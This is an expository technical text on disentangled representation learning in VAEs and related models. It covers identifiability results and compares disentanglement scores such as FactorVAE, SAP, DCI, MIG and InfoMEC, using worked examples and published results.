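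The researchers tested the score on three image datasets, each with two cyclic factors of 64 values, and gave most models four components, the minimum for the linear version. The ordinary VAE, the β-VAE and related methods all scored badly. A VAE trained partly on pairs of images with a known transformation between them scored close to zero on two datasets and very well on the third. The comparison favours this model because the researchers built the group structure and circular components into it. Two widely used scores that reward a single component per factor stayed low for these good linear representations, so a low value on them can reflect a cyclic factor rather than entanglement.

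An earlier measure, Factor Leakage, counts the components that respond to each subgroup. Tonnaer objects that the definition doesn't limit this number.

Most of these methods need the designer to supply extra information. Tonnaer and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues that a model cannot infer a linear symmetric representation from unlabelled images alone, and also needs access to the transformations between them. Some methods also require a person to specify which components a transformation affects. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) describes a method that learns both the transformations and which components they affect.

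### What it means to recover the factors

Identifiability concerns what a model can infer from its data. Suppose an unknown decoder f turned the true factors y into each observation, x = f(y). A trained model has its own components z and its own decoder f̂. With unlimited data, training can make the model reproduce the distribution of the observations, but many different models may do so. The factors are identifiable up to a certain kind of change if, in every model that reproduces this distribution, the components differ from the true factors only by that kind of change.

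Three kinds are common. Let y₁ be an object's position and y₂ its size, which is positive:

| Allowed change | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder and rescale | 3y₂ | −2y₁ |
| Reorder and change each factor smoothly | log y₂ | y₁ + y₁³ |
| Mix linearly, in a way that can be undone | y₁ + y₂ | y₁ − y₂ |

The first two leave every component with a single factor, so both count as disentangled under the matching definitions. The second may make a factor harder to read, because a linear predictor cannot recover y₂ from log y₂. With linear mixing, neither component represents a single factor, but half the sum of the two components gives the position exactly and half their difference gives the size. A guarantee up to linear mixing therefore ensures explicitness but not modularity.

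Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, use the second kind of change to define complete disentanglement. They describe weaker results with the map

$$v=f^{-1}\circ\hat f,$$

which converts the learned components into the true factors. From it they draw a graph with an arrow from component j to factor i whenever the value of yᵢ depends on zⱼ. Under complete disentanglement, each factor receives exactly one arrow and each component sends exactly one. If every component has an arrow to every factor, the representation is fully entangled. Lachapelle and colleagues call everything in between partial disentanglement.

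Their example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, where the factors are the three horizontal positions. A representation with one component for the tree and two that both mix the robot with the ball is partially disentangled, and someone who needs only the tree's position can use it without difficulty. The label "partially disentangled" also covers a representation that lacks just one of the nine arrows possible with three factors, so the graph is more informative.

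### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* contains the best-known negative result in the field. The theorem states that, for two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many invertible maps mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while leaving their joint distribution unchanged.

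A simple example with two independent standard Gaussian factors shows why. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new independent standard Gaussians, because the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. A decoder that rotates the new factors back and then applies the original decoder produces the same images with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot determine which pair generated them, and a representation that matches one pair is entangled with respect to the other.

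The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation. The proof converts each factor to a standard Gaussian separately, rotates the Gaussians, and converts them back. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both equal 0.5, their Gaussian values are (0, 0), which a rotation leaves in place, so both new factors are also 0.5. If the first factor rises to 0.84, the Gaussian values become about (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives about (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives about (0.76, 0.76). Changing one original factor therefore changes both new ones, even though the new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

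The same problem arises in the two-bit example, which involves no Gaussians. A program could have generated the same four images, equally often, from colour and shape or from colour and colour XOR shape, so the image frequencies give no reason to prefer code A to code C.

The proof applies only to independent factors, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data, but they point out that a method can still succeed in practice if it is biased towards some solutions and real data happen to suit that bias. The β-VAE, which sets the noise separately for each component, is biased in this way. Its bias may not suit a given dataset, and the experiment published with the theorem, on more than 12,000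 models, found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

### What makes recovery possible

One way around the theorem is to restrict the decoder. If the decoder is linear and the factors are independent and not Gaussian, a classical result on independent component analysis guarantees that the factors can be recovered. For flexible decoders, researchers usually add information about how the observations were generated.

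Lachapelle and colleagues combine several sources of such information, including auxiliary variables, which are recorded alongside each observation. Examples are the time, the environment or an agent's action. In the robot example, a remote control turns the wheels, and the model sees the control signals as well as the images. Having an auxiliary variable is not enough to recover the true factors. They construct a case in which the factors depend on past factors and Gaussian noise, and an action directly affects only one factor. A rotation again gives a second model that produces the same observations, but in which the action can affect every factor.

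They solve this by assuming that the influences are sparse, meaning that each action affects only a few factors and each factor depends on only a few others. Suppose the control moves the robot but not the ball. The control affects both components if they are "robot plus ball" and "robot minus ball", but only one if each object has its own component. Training therefore selects a model with the fewest influences among those that fit the data.

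This guarantees that if some action affects factor i but not factor j, the true factor i does not depend on the component matched to factor j. If the only action is the control, which affects only the robot, one component is sure to represent the robot alone, but the other two may still be mixtures. Full separation requires that, for every pair of factors, each is affected by an action that does not affect the other. This holds if each factor has an action that affects only that factor, or if three actions each affect a different pair of the three objects.

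Interventions, which deliberately change how some factors behave, fit the same rule. Training requires knowing which intervention took place but not which factors it affected.

Dependencies over time can replace actions. The theory guarantees complete disentanglement if each object's position depends on its own past and no two objects influence each other. The tree, robot and ball satisfy this as long as the robot can push the ball but the ball doesn't affect the robot. If the robot starts to follow the ball, the two influence each other, and the theory no longer guarantees that their positions will be separated.

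These theorems assume unlimited data, influences that are strong and varied enough, and no influence between factors within one time step. Lachapelle and colleagues consider the last assumption reasonable when observations are frequent. It is harder to defend for slowly sampled data, where one object may have pushed another between two images.

Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, connect identifiability with symmetry. Their model receives groups of image pairs, each pair showing a scene before and after a transformation. All the pairs in a group share the same transformation, which is not labelled. The model estimates a matrix from the codes of the pairs in a group, applies it to a new image's code, and learns to pick the correct result from a set of alternatives. They prove that, with sufficiently varied data, a perfect fit recovers the true factors up to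 an invertible linear mixing, together with the matrices that transform them.

A linear mixture of the true factors could be completely entangled under the matching definitions. Under the linear symmetry definition, the mixture is disentangled if the true factors are, because mixing the whole representation linearly only changes the directions of the subspaces.

On artificial data, a linear readout of the representation explained more than 99% of the variance in the true factors. On a version of dSprites with wrapped positions, the predicted code was among the five nearest matches to the correct image in 99.9% of tests with 20,000 candidates. A classifier identified the object's shape and size from the same representation only 74% of the time. Standard contrastive training allowed almost 100% accuracy on that task but learned nothing useful about the transformations.

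### How many components each definition calls for

The symmetry definition sets a minimum representation size, which depends on the group, but no maximum. In the linear version, a cycle with more than two positions needs two components. Copies of components are acceptable if they stay in the right subspace, so a larger representation is neither better nor worse by this standard.

Identifiability theorems usually require an exact number of components. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the number of factors d is known and that the model has as many components, m = d. Their map v must convert components into factors and back without loss, which rules out a model with a spare copy of one factor. They also let every factor range over the whole number line, which excludes cyclic factors such as hue. Schmidt and colleagues can include cyclic factors because they count the coordinates on which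 matrices act. For the two wrapped positions on the grid, they would count four coordinates, a sine and a cosine for each position, which is the same minimum that Higgins and colleagues reach.

In practice d is rarely known, so Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of getting it wrong. Their artificial data had three coordinates that the transformations changed and three that stayed fixed. Using the wrong number of components for the fixed part did little harm unless that number was one. For the changing part, accuracy at finding the transformed input (lookup accuracy) peaked clearly at the correct number, three. Recovery of the true factors levelled off beyond three, so it did little to show when the representation was too large. Lookup accuracy also doesn't require the true factors, and the researchers used it to choose the size in their other experiments. They add that the changing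 and fixed parts can be expected to separate cleanly only when the changing part has the minimum number of components.

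## Scores from interventions and trained predictors

Researchers can use the scores in this section to compare models only when they know the true factors, as in datasets such as dSprites. Locatello and colleagues divide these scores into two groups. Intervention scores measure how the components respond when one factor is fixed and the others vary. For the other scores, researchers build a matrix that relates each component to each factor, often using trained predictors, and reduce it to a single number.

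### Guessing which factor stayed fixed

The BetaVAE score appeared in 2017 together with β-VAE. It measures how well a simple classifier can tell from the components which factor stayed the same. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Pick a factor and one of its values at random. Draw 64 pairs of images that all have this value, and let the other factors vary.
2. Encode the images and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, separately for each component.
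3. Average the differences over the 64 pairs. The resulting m numbers form one example, and its label is the factor picked in step 1.
4. Produce 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples in this way, train a linear classifier on the first set, and report its accuracy on the second.

If a component stores only the fixed factor, its average difference is zero, and the classifier can learn to identify the factor from which component is zero. Guessing at random among d factors gives an accuracy of 1/d, which would be 20% for the five factors of dSprites.

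In the two-bit example, code A's average differences are about (0, ½) when colour is fixed and (½, 0) when shape is fixed, so the classifier separates the two cases perfectly. Code C, which stores colour and colour XOR shape, gives about (0, ½) and (½, ½). These are just as easy to separate, so code C also scores 100%. The classifier needs a distinct pattern for each factor, but the pattern can involve several components. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same problem with eight components, each a weighted sum of two factors. The score stayed perfect even when the two weights were equal.

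A representation can also get a perfect score while leaving out a factor. Suppose that a code stores colour in one component and a constant in the other. Fixing the colour gives (0, 0) and fixing the shape gives about (½, 0), so the classifier is always right, although the code contains nothing about shape. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain that if all but one of the factors have their own components, the classifier can recognise the remaining factor when it is fixed, because none of those components has a difference of zero. They show that a β-VAE trained on dSprites scored 100% in a test that left out the shape factor, although it ignored orientation and used three components for the two positions and the scale.

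Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to avoid this failure. It uses variances instead of differences and a majority vote instead of a linear classifier. With the settings of Locatello and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Encode 10,000 random images and compute the variance of each component. Discard components with a variance below 0.05, because they are practically inactive.
2. Pick a factor and a value at random, and draw 64 images that share this value.
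3. Compute the variance of each component over the 64 images and divide it by the variance from step 1. The component with the lowest ratio gets a vote for the picked factor.
4. After 10,000 votes, assign each component to the factor for which it received the most votes. The score is the share of 5,000 new votes that this assignment predicts correctly.

The code with colour and a constant now scores only about 50%, because its one active component gets every vote. The vote also has no training settings to tune, whereas a linear classifier's result can depend on how it was trained.

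But the FactorVAE score considers only which component varies least, and ignores how much it still varies. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give an example with three independent standard Gaussian factors:

$$z_1=0.5y_1+0.4y_2+0.5y_3,$$
$$z_2=0.4y_1+0.5y_2+0.5y_3,$$
$$z_3=0.4y_1+0.4y_2+0.6y_3.$$

Every component mixes all three factors almost equally. Fixing y₁ removes 38% (0.25/0.66) of the variance of z₁ but only about 24% of the variance of each other component, so the vote goes to z₁. Likewise, the vote goes to z₂ when y₂ is fixed and to z₃ when y₃ is fixed. With batches of 128 images, the score was 1.

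For code C, the FactorVAE score depends on chance. When the shape is fixed, the second component is either a copy of the first or its opposite, so the two have exactly the same variance in every batch. The vote then depends on the tiny difference between their overall variances in step 1. If the second component varied slightly more among the 10,000 images, it gets every vote for shape and code C scores 100%. If the first varied more, it gets the votes for both factors and the score is about 50%.

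This leniency matters because researchers still use the score in published comparisons. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several recent image models. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, the DisDiff model has a FactorVAE score of 0.976 but a DCI disentanglement score, described below, of only 0.232.

### How far the best component is ahead

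In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan became dissatisfied with the BetaVAE score while comparing β-VAE with their own model, a VAE that penalises correlations between components. On dSprites, one version of their model scored 98.7% and a β-VAE with β = 60 scored 95.7%. But when they changed one component at a time and looked at the decoded images, they found that the β-VAE had separated the factors better, although its images were blurry.

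Their alternative is the separated attribute predictability score, or SAP. For each factor i and component j, it needs a number Sᵢⱼ that measures how well the component predicts the factor by itself. If the factor is continuous, Sᵢⱼ is the squared correlation between the two. If the factor is a category, Sᵢⱼ is the accuracy of a classifier that applies thresholds to the component, with every category counted equally. Inactive components get 0. The score is the average lead of the best component over the runner-up:

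$$\text{SAP}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(S_{i,\text{best}}-S_{i,\text{second}}\right).$$

With squared correlations, code A has a lead of 1 for both factors, so its SAP is 1. Code B stores colour twice, so the two copies tie and the lead for colour is 0. Its lead for shape is 1, which gives a SAP of 0.5. Code C also gets 0.5, because its lead is 1 for colour but 0 for shape, since neither component alone is correlated with shape. The same SAP can therefore mean that a factor has two perfect components or that it has none. If classification accuracy replaces the squared correlation, even code A gets 0.5, because an unrelated component still predicts a binary factor with equally likely values correctly half the time.

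Kumar and colleagues compared SAP scores with decoded images on dSprites, and the scores of 0.55 for the β-VAE and 0.19 for their own model matched what they saw. SAP measures compactness rather than modularity, and they point out that a high score doesn't rule out a component that stores two factors.

Squared correlation detects only straight-line relations. Sepliarskaia and colleagues take two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 and store each in its own component as its fifteenth power. This representation is perfectly disentangled, but the squared correlation is

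$$\frac{(1/17)^2}{(1/3)(1/31)}\approx 0.32,$$

so the SAP is only 0.32. The opposite error is possible too. If an extra component holds the sum of the twenty-fifth powers of both factors, it depends on both but is only weakly correlated with either. By the formula, the SAP is still about 0.9 (Sepliarskaia and colleagues report 0.98).

### Matching by correlation, and R squared

Research on identifiability often uses the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. The calculation starts with the correlation between every factor and every component, ignoring the sign. It then pairs each factor with a different component so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

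$$\text{MCC}=\frac1d\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}\!\left(y_i,z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where π(i) is the component paired with factor i. An MCC of 1 means that every factor has a component that equals it up to shifting and rescaling, which is the strictest of the guarantees discussed earlier.

Code A has an MCC of 1. So does code B, because the pairing leaves one copy of colour unused. Code C gets 0.5, the average of 1 for colour and 0 for shape. Low values are harder to interpret than high ones, because thorough mixing doesn't bring the MCC down to zero. If two independent standard Gaussian factors are rotated by 45 degrees, every correlation has an absolute value of 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71 even though each component mixes the two factors equally.

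Pearson correlation also penalises a component that stores its factor on a nonlinear scale. In the fifteenth-power example, it gives an MCC of √0.32, or about 0.57. Rank correlation gives 1 because it compares only the order of the values. Rank correlation therefore suits guarantees that allow a smooth change to each factor, provided the change preserves or reverses the order of its values.

R squared (R²) measures how much of a factor's variance a predictor explains. If ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction for sample k and ȳᵢ is the factor's average, then

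$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{(k)}-\hat y_i^{(k)}\right)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{(k)}-\bar y_i\right)^2}.$$

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictor does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value, which is possible on new data, means it does worse. When the predictor is a straight line fitted to one component, R² is the squared correlation used in SAP. More often, the predictor receives the whole representation. A linear predictor then tests whether the factors can be recovered up to linear mixing, so the pair rotated by 45 degrees gets a 1. For the shape in code C, a linear predictor gets 0 and a sufficiently flexible one gets 1. R² for the whole representation measures explicitness or information content, depending on the predictor, but not how the components divide up the factors.

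### DCI and its importance matrix

Eastwood and Williams designed DCI to compute three scores from the same predictors. Disentanglement is their name for modularity, completeness is their name for compactness, and informativeness measures how well the factors can be predicted. For each factor, they train a predictor that receives all m components. They then extract a matrix in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of component j for predicting factor i. The formulas below follow the version by Eastwood and colleagues, in which the importances for each factor add up to 1.

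The disentanglement score asks how each component divides its importance among the factors. It uses the shares

$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}R_{kj}},\qquad D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{d}P_{ij}\log_d P_{ij}.$$

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares. Because the logarithm has base d, the entropy is 1 when a component is equally important for all d factors, which gives Dⱼ = 0. If a component is important for only one factor, Dⱼ = 1. The overall score is a weighted average in which unimportant components count for little:

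$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\rho_j D_j,\qquad \rho_j=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}R_{ij}.$$

Completeness applies the same idea to each factor, with a logarithm of base m because the importance is now divided among m components:

$$C_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_{ij}\log_m R_{ij},\qquad C=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}C_i.$$

Informativeness is the average prediction error in the original paper. Eastwood and colleagues subtract the error from 1, so that higher is better.

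To apply this to the two-bit example, suppose that the predictors are flexible and give equal weight to components that are equally useful. The importances are then:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code B, colour | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Code B, shape | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code C, colour | 1 | 0 | – |
| Code C, shape | ½ | ½ | – |

In code B, every component is important for only one factor, so every Dⱼ is 1 and the disentanglement score is 1. For completeness, m = 3:

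$$C_{\text{colour}}=1+2\cdot\tfrac12\log_3\tfrac12=1-0.63=0.37,\qquad C_{\text{shape}}=1.$$

The average is about 0.68.

In code C, the first component has an importance of 1 for colour and ½ for shape, which gives shares of ⅔ and ⅓. The second is important only for shape. Since d = 2,

$$D_1=1+\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23+\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13=1-0.918=0.082,\qquad D_2=1.$$

The weights are 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the disentanglement score is 0.75 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.31. Colour has a completeness of 1, and shape has a completeness of 0 because its importance is divided equally between the two components. The average completeness is 0.5.

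DCI thus distinguishes all three codes, since code A gets 1 for both scores. But the high value of D₂ is misleading, because the second component of code C is the entangled one under a definition based on dependence. It gets the maximum score because it isn't needed to predict colour. DCI measures which components help to predict a factor, and this can differ from which factors change a component.

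Sepliarskaia and colleagues also object to the use of entropy. In their example, each of 11 components has a share of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. The disentanglement score is 0.6, which they consider too low for components that mainly represent one factor. If the remaining 0.2 all went to a single other factor, the score would be 0.79. Entropy therefore lowers the score more when the same 0.2 is spread over many factors than when it goes to one. Whether that is a fault depends on the application.

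### Adding explicitness and size

To score information content and ease of use separately, Eastwood and colleagues extended DCI to DCI-ES, which adds scores for explicitness (E) and size (S). Size is simply

$$S=\frac dm,$$

which is 1 for codes A and C and ⅔ for code B.

For explicitness, they train predictors of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T. Capacity can mean the number of parameters in a neural network or the depth of a decision tree. Let ℓₜ be the error on new data at capacity κₜ, and let ℓ* be the lowest error reached, at step t*. The area between the error curve and its lowest point is

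$$A=\sum_{t=2}^{t^*}\left(\frac{\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t}{2}-\ell^*\right)(\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1}).$$

The explicitness score compares it with the area of a triangle:

$$E=1-\frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_b-\ell_0)},$$

where ℓ_b is the error of a baseline such as always guessing the average, and ℓ₀ is the best possible error, usually 0. E is 1 if the simplest predictor already does as well as any. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows. The overall score is the average over the factors.

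The shape in code C can be tested with predictors of capacity 0, 1 and 2, where capacity 0 is linear. The linear predictor has a squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing ½ every time. If capacity 1 is enough to compute the XOR, the error drops to 0 there. The area is then 0.125, the triangle is ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and E = 0.5. Testing up to capacity 10 would raise the triangle to 1.25 and E to 0.9 for the same code. Scores are therefore comparable only over the same range of capacities, which Eastwood and colleagues recommend using where possible.

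The new scores make it possible to relate DCI to identifiability. Suppose that m = d, that the disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores are all 1, and that an importance is zero exactly when the predictor doesn't depend on the component. Then the representation recovers the factors up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each factor. If informativeness and explicitness are 1 and the simplest predictor is linear, the representation is guaranteed to recover the factors only up to linear mixing.

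Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding various objects. The seven factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two rotations of the arm. They trained plain autoencoders with different numbers of components and used small neural networks as predictors:

| Components (m) | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size (7/m) |
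|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Increasing the size to 10 components added most of the information, and going from 10 to 100 made the representations easier to use. The autoencoder with five components was slightly more explicit than the one with seven, although it had lost much more information, because E compares each representation with its own lowest error. Part of the advantage of the large representations comes from the method, which measures capacity by counting only the parameters beyond those of a linear predictor. A linear predictor with 500 inputs has many more parameters than one with 10.

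The researchers also checked whether the scores predict performance on later tasks. They trained 30 models on MPI3D-Real and gave each 14 artificial tasks, such as predicting a weighted sum of the factors or whether a factor was above its median. Explicitness scores computed with neural network predictors had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance, while disentanglement scores had 0.15. This is weaker support for explicitness than it seems. The tasks were simple functions of the factors and the researchers solved them with linear predictors, so explicitness should do well because it measures how easily simple predictors can read the factors.

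### Why the predictor changes the result

Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor, lasso and random forests. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and a component's importance is the size of its weight. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a component's importance depends on how often the trees split on it. On the teapot images, the ordinary VAE's prediction error was 0.37 with lasso and 0.09 with a random forest, while InfoGAN's fell only from 0.23 to 0.13. InfoGAN was the most informative model under lasso, but less informative than both the VAE and the β-VAE under the random forest. The models represented the viewing angle with sine-like components, which a linear predictor cannot fully use.

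When a code contains copies, as code B does for colour, lasso can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the penalty or the error. It may put all the weight on one copy, which raises the completeness of colour from 0.37 to 1. In a test by Carbonneau and colleagues with duplicated components, lasso gave perfect completeness and a random forest did not. Lasso also gave scores above 0.3 for disentanglement and completeness when the representation was pure noise. The penalty sets some weights to zero, and the few that remain look like a clear structure.

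Even with decision trees, the importances depend on how they are calculated. To predict the shape from code C, a tree splits on one component and then the other, and the first split doesn't improve the prediction. If importance means the improvement from each split, the component used in the second split gets all the importance. If that is component 2, code C scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness, as code A does, but if it is component 1, disentanglement is 0. Averaging over many randomised trees brings the importances closer to the equal weights assumed above.

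The effect can be large on real images. These are some of the results of Eastwood and colleagues on MPI3D-Real:

| Representation | Disentanglement, neural network | Disentanglement, random forest | Explicitness, neural network | Explicitness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
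| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

When measured with a random forest, raw pixels are more than twice as disentangled as the β-VAE. One likely reason is that a tree can rely on a few convenient pixels for each factor, such as a corner pixel for the background colour, and the score then gives little weight to the other pixels. The linear mixture is perfectly explicit when measured with a neural network, which starts with a linear predictor. It is less explicit when measured with a random forest, because the trees split on one component at a time and need many splits to approximate a weighted sum.

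Carbonneau and colleagues consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice among the scores they reviewed. It handles curved relations and doesn't require dividing continuous values into bins. But it was by far the slowest to compute, and a badly tuned forest that fits noise in the training data can make a representation look less modular and compact than it is. Locatello and colleagues use a different predictor, gradient boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct the remaining errors. DCI values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same predictor, settings and measure of importance.

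## Scores from mutual information

DCI values depend on the choice of predictor, but mutual information requires no predictor and captures any kind of statistical dependence. A component that stores the fifteenth power of a factor has the same mutual information with the factor as a component that stores it unchanged, although SAP penalises the fifteenth power heavily.

Most of the scores below start from a table with a row for each factor and a column for each component. The entry in row i and column j is I(zⱼ; yᵢ). These are the entries for the two-bit example, in bits:

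| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, colour | 1 | 0 | – |
| Code A, shape | 0 | 1 | – |
| Code B, colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code B, shape | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code C, colour | 1 | 0 | – |
| Code C, shape | 0 | 0 | – |

Dividing each row by the entropy of its factor gives Nᵢⱼ = I(zⱼ; yᵢ)/H(yᵢ), the share of the uncertainty about the factor that the component removes. For a discrete factor, this share lies between 0 and 1. Colour and shape each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the division leaves the values here unchanged.

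### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. It is the lead of the most informative component over the runner-up, averaged over the factors:

$$\text{MIG}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(N_{i,\text{best}}-N_{i,\text{second}}\right).$$

MIG has the same form as SAP and also measures compactness. Code A has a gap of 1 for both factors, so its MIG is 1. In code B the two copies of colour tie, so the gap for colour is 0. The gap for shape is 1, and the MIG is 0.5. Code C has a gap of 1 for colour. Neither of its components gives any information about shape on its own, so the gap for shape is 0 − 0 = 0 and the MIG is again 0.5. MIG can therefore be the same whether a factor is duplicated or hidden in a combination of components.

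A MIG of 1 doesn't rule out entanglement either. If one component has four values and stores both colour and shape, while the other is constant, both gaps are 1.

A gap near 0 can have other causes. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, MIG was 0 when the representation held two or four copies of each factor, and when it stored angles as a sine and a cosine. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports another cause, which it calls factor disintegration. In VAEs trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects in a room, two almost independent components each controlled part of the range of a single hue. The gap is small in this case even though neither component copies the other.

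### Scores for modularity

Ridgeway and Mozer read the same table by column. For component j, let i* be the factor about which it gives the most information. The modularity score of the component is

$$M_j=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq i^*}I(z_j;y_i)^2}{(d-1)\,I(z_j;y_{i^*})^2},$$

and the overall score is the average over the components. A component that is informative about only one factor gets 1, and one that is equally informative about all of them gets 0. The score is lenient between these extremes. With eight factors, a component that gives equal information about two of them gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

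The score also doesn't show whether every factor is present, since a representation whose three dimensions all encode colour would score 1. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore report it with an explicitness score. To compute this, they train a logistic classifier for each value of each factor and measure how often it ranks an image with that value above an image without it.

Dividing by the largest entry can also make a component of pure noise seem to encode mainly one factor, because its estimated entries are all small but can still differ greatly in proportion to one another. Carbonneau and colleagues found that this made the score too high in most of their experiments. In another test, they kept a perfect representation of eight factors but measured only some of them. The modularity score fell below its maximum because it cannot exclude components that store unmeasured factors.

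Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed three scores under the name InfoMEC. Their modularity score, InfoM, uses the largest entry in each column as a share of the column's total:

$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}-\frac1d}{1-\frac1d}.$$

The share is at least 1/d, and the rescaling moves this minimum to 0. The compactness score, InfoC, does the same for rows:

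$$\text{InfoC}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}-\frac1m}{1-\frac1m}.$$

In both formulas, m counts only active components. Hsu and colleagues remove discrete components that never change and continuous components whose range is less than a twentieth of the largest range.

InfoM uses the largest entry's share of the total instead of its gap to the second-largest entry, because the gap ignores all the smaller entries. For example, if one component has the entries 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 for five factors, and another has 0.6 followed by four entries of 0.2, the gap is 0.4 for both, but the shares are 0.75 and 0.43. InfoM is also stricter than Ridgeway and Mozer's score. It gives 0.43 instead of 0.86 to a component that is equally informative about two of eight factors and uninformative about the rest.

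The third score, InfoE, measures explicitness and again requires predictors. It tests how well predictors with severely limited capacity can recover each factor from all the components together.

When a representation has more active components than factors, InfoM and InfoC cannot both be 1, because perfect modularity then requires at least two components to encode the same factor. On Shapes3D, an autoencoder by Hsu and colleagues that limits each component to a few learned values scored 0.99 on InfoM but 0.53 on InfoC. A β-TCVAE, Chen and colleagues' VAE with an extra penalty on total correlation, had a higher InfoC of 0.62. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) prioritizes modularity because of this conflict.

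### Do and Tran's variants

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a family of scores, some of which do not need the factors. RMIG, or robust MIG, uses the same gap as MIG but estimates it in a way that also works for photographs with labels and for continuous factors. JEMMIG adds a charge for anything else that the best component stores:

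$$\text{JEMMIG}_i=H(z_{\text{best}},y_i)-I(z_{\text{best}};y_i)+I(z_{\text{second}};y_i).$$

Lower JEMMIG scores are better, and the overall score is the average over the factors. The component that stores both colour and shape has a joint entropy of 2 bits with either factor, so its JEMMIG is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit, even though the same code has a perfect MIG score.

JEMMIG also penalizes a component for being more precise than the factor requires. Do and Tran trained FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's VAE with a penalty on total correlation, on dSprites. They divided the components into 100 bins, which match the 32 horizontal positions better than the six scales. RMIG was almost the same for scale (0.71) and horizontal position (0.72), but JEMMIG, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was worse for scale (0.34 against 0.29).

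WSEPIN measures how much each component reveals about the input x that the other components, z₋ⱼ, do not:

$$\text{WSEPIN}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\rho_j\,I(x;z_j\mid z_{-j}),\qquad \rho_j=\frac{I(x;z_j)}{\sum_{k}I(x;z_k)}.$$

The weights matter when models differ in size. Suppose two models each have five useful components, but one also has five components of pure noise and the other has fifteen. A plain average would rank the second model lower, although the two are equally disentangled. SEPIN@k handles this by averaging only the k highest values instead of using weights. A stricter variant, WINDIN, replaces the conditional information with I(x;zⱼ) − I(zⱼ;z₋ⱼ), which can be negative.

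MISJED for a pair of components is H(zⱼ) + H(zₖ) minus the joint entropy of the encoder's means for the two components. It adds a penalty for noise because plain mutual information between two components is lowest when both are independent noise.

The main scores for the three codes are as follows:

| Score | What it measures | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | Compactness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
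| Modularity score | Modularity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| InfoM | Modularity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| InfoC | Compactness | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 to 1 |
| JEMMIG (bits, 0 is best) | All three properties together | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
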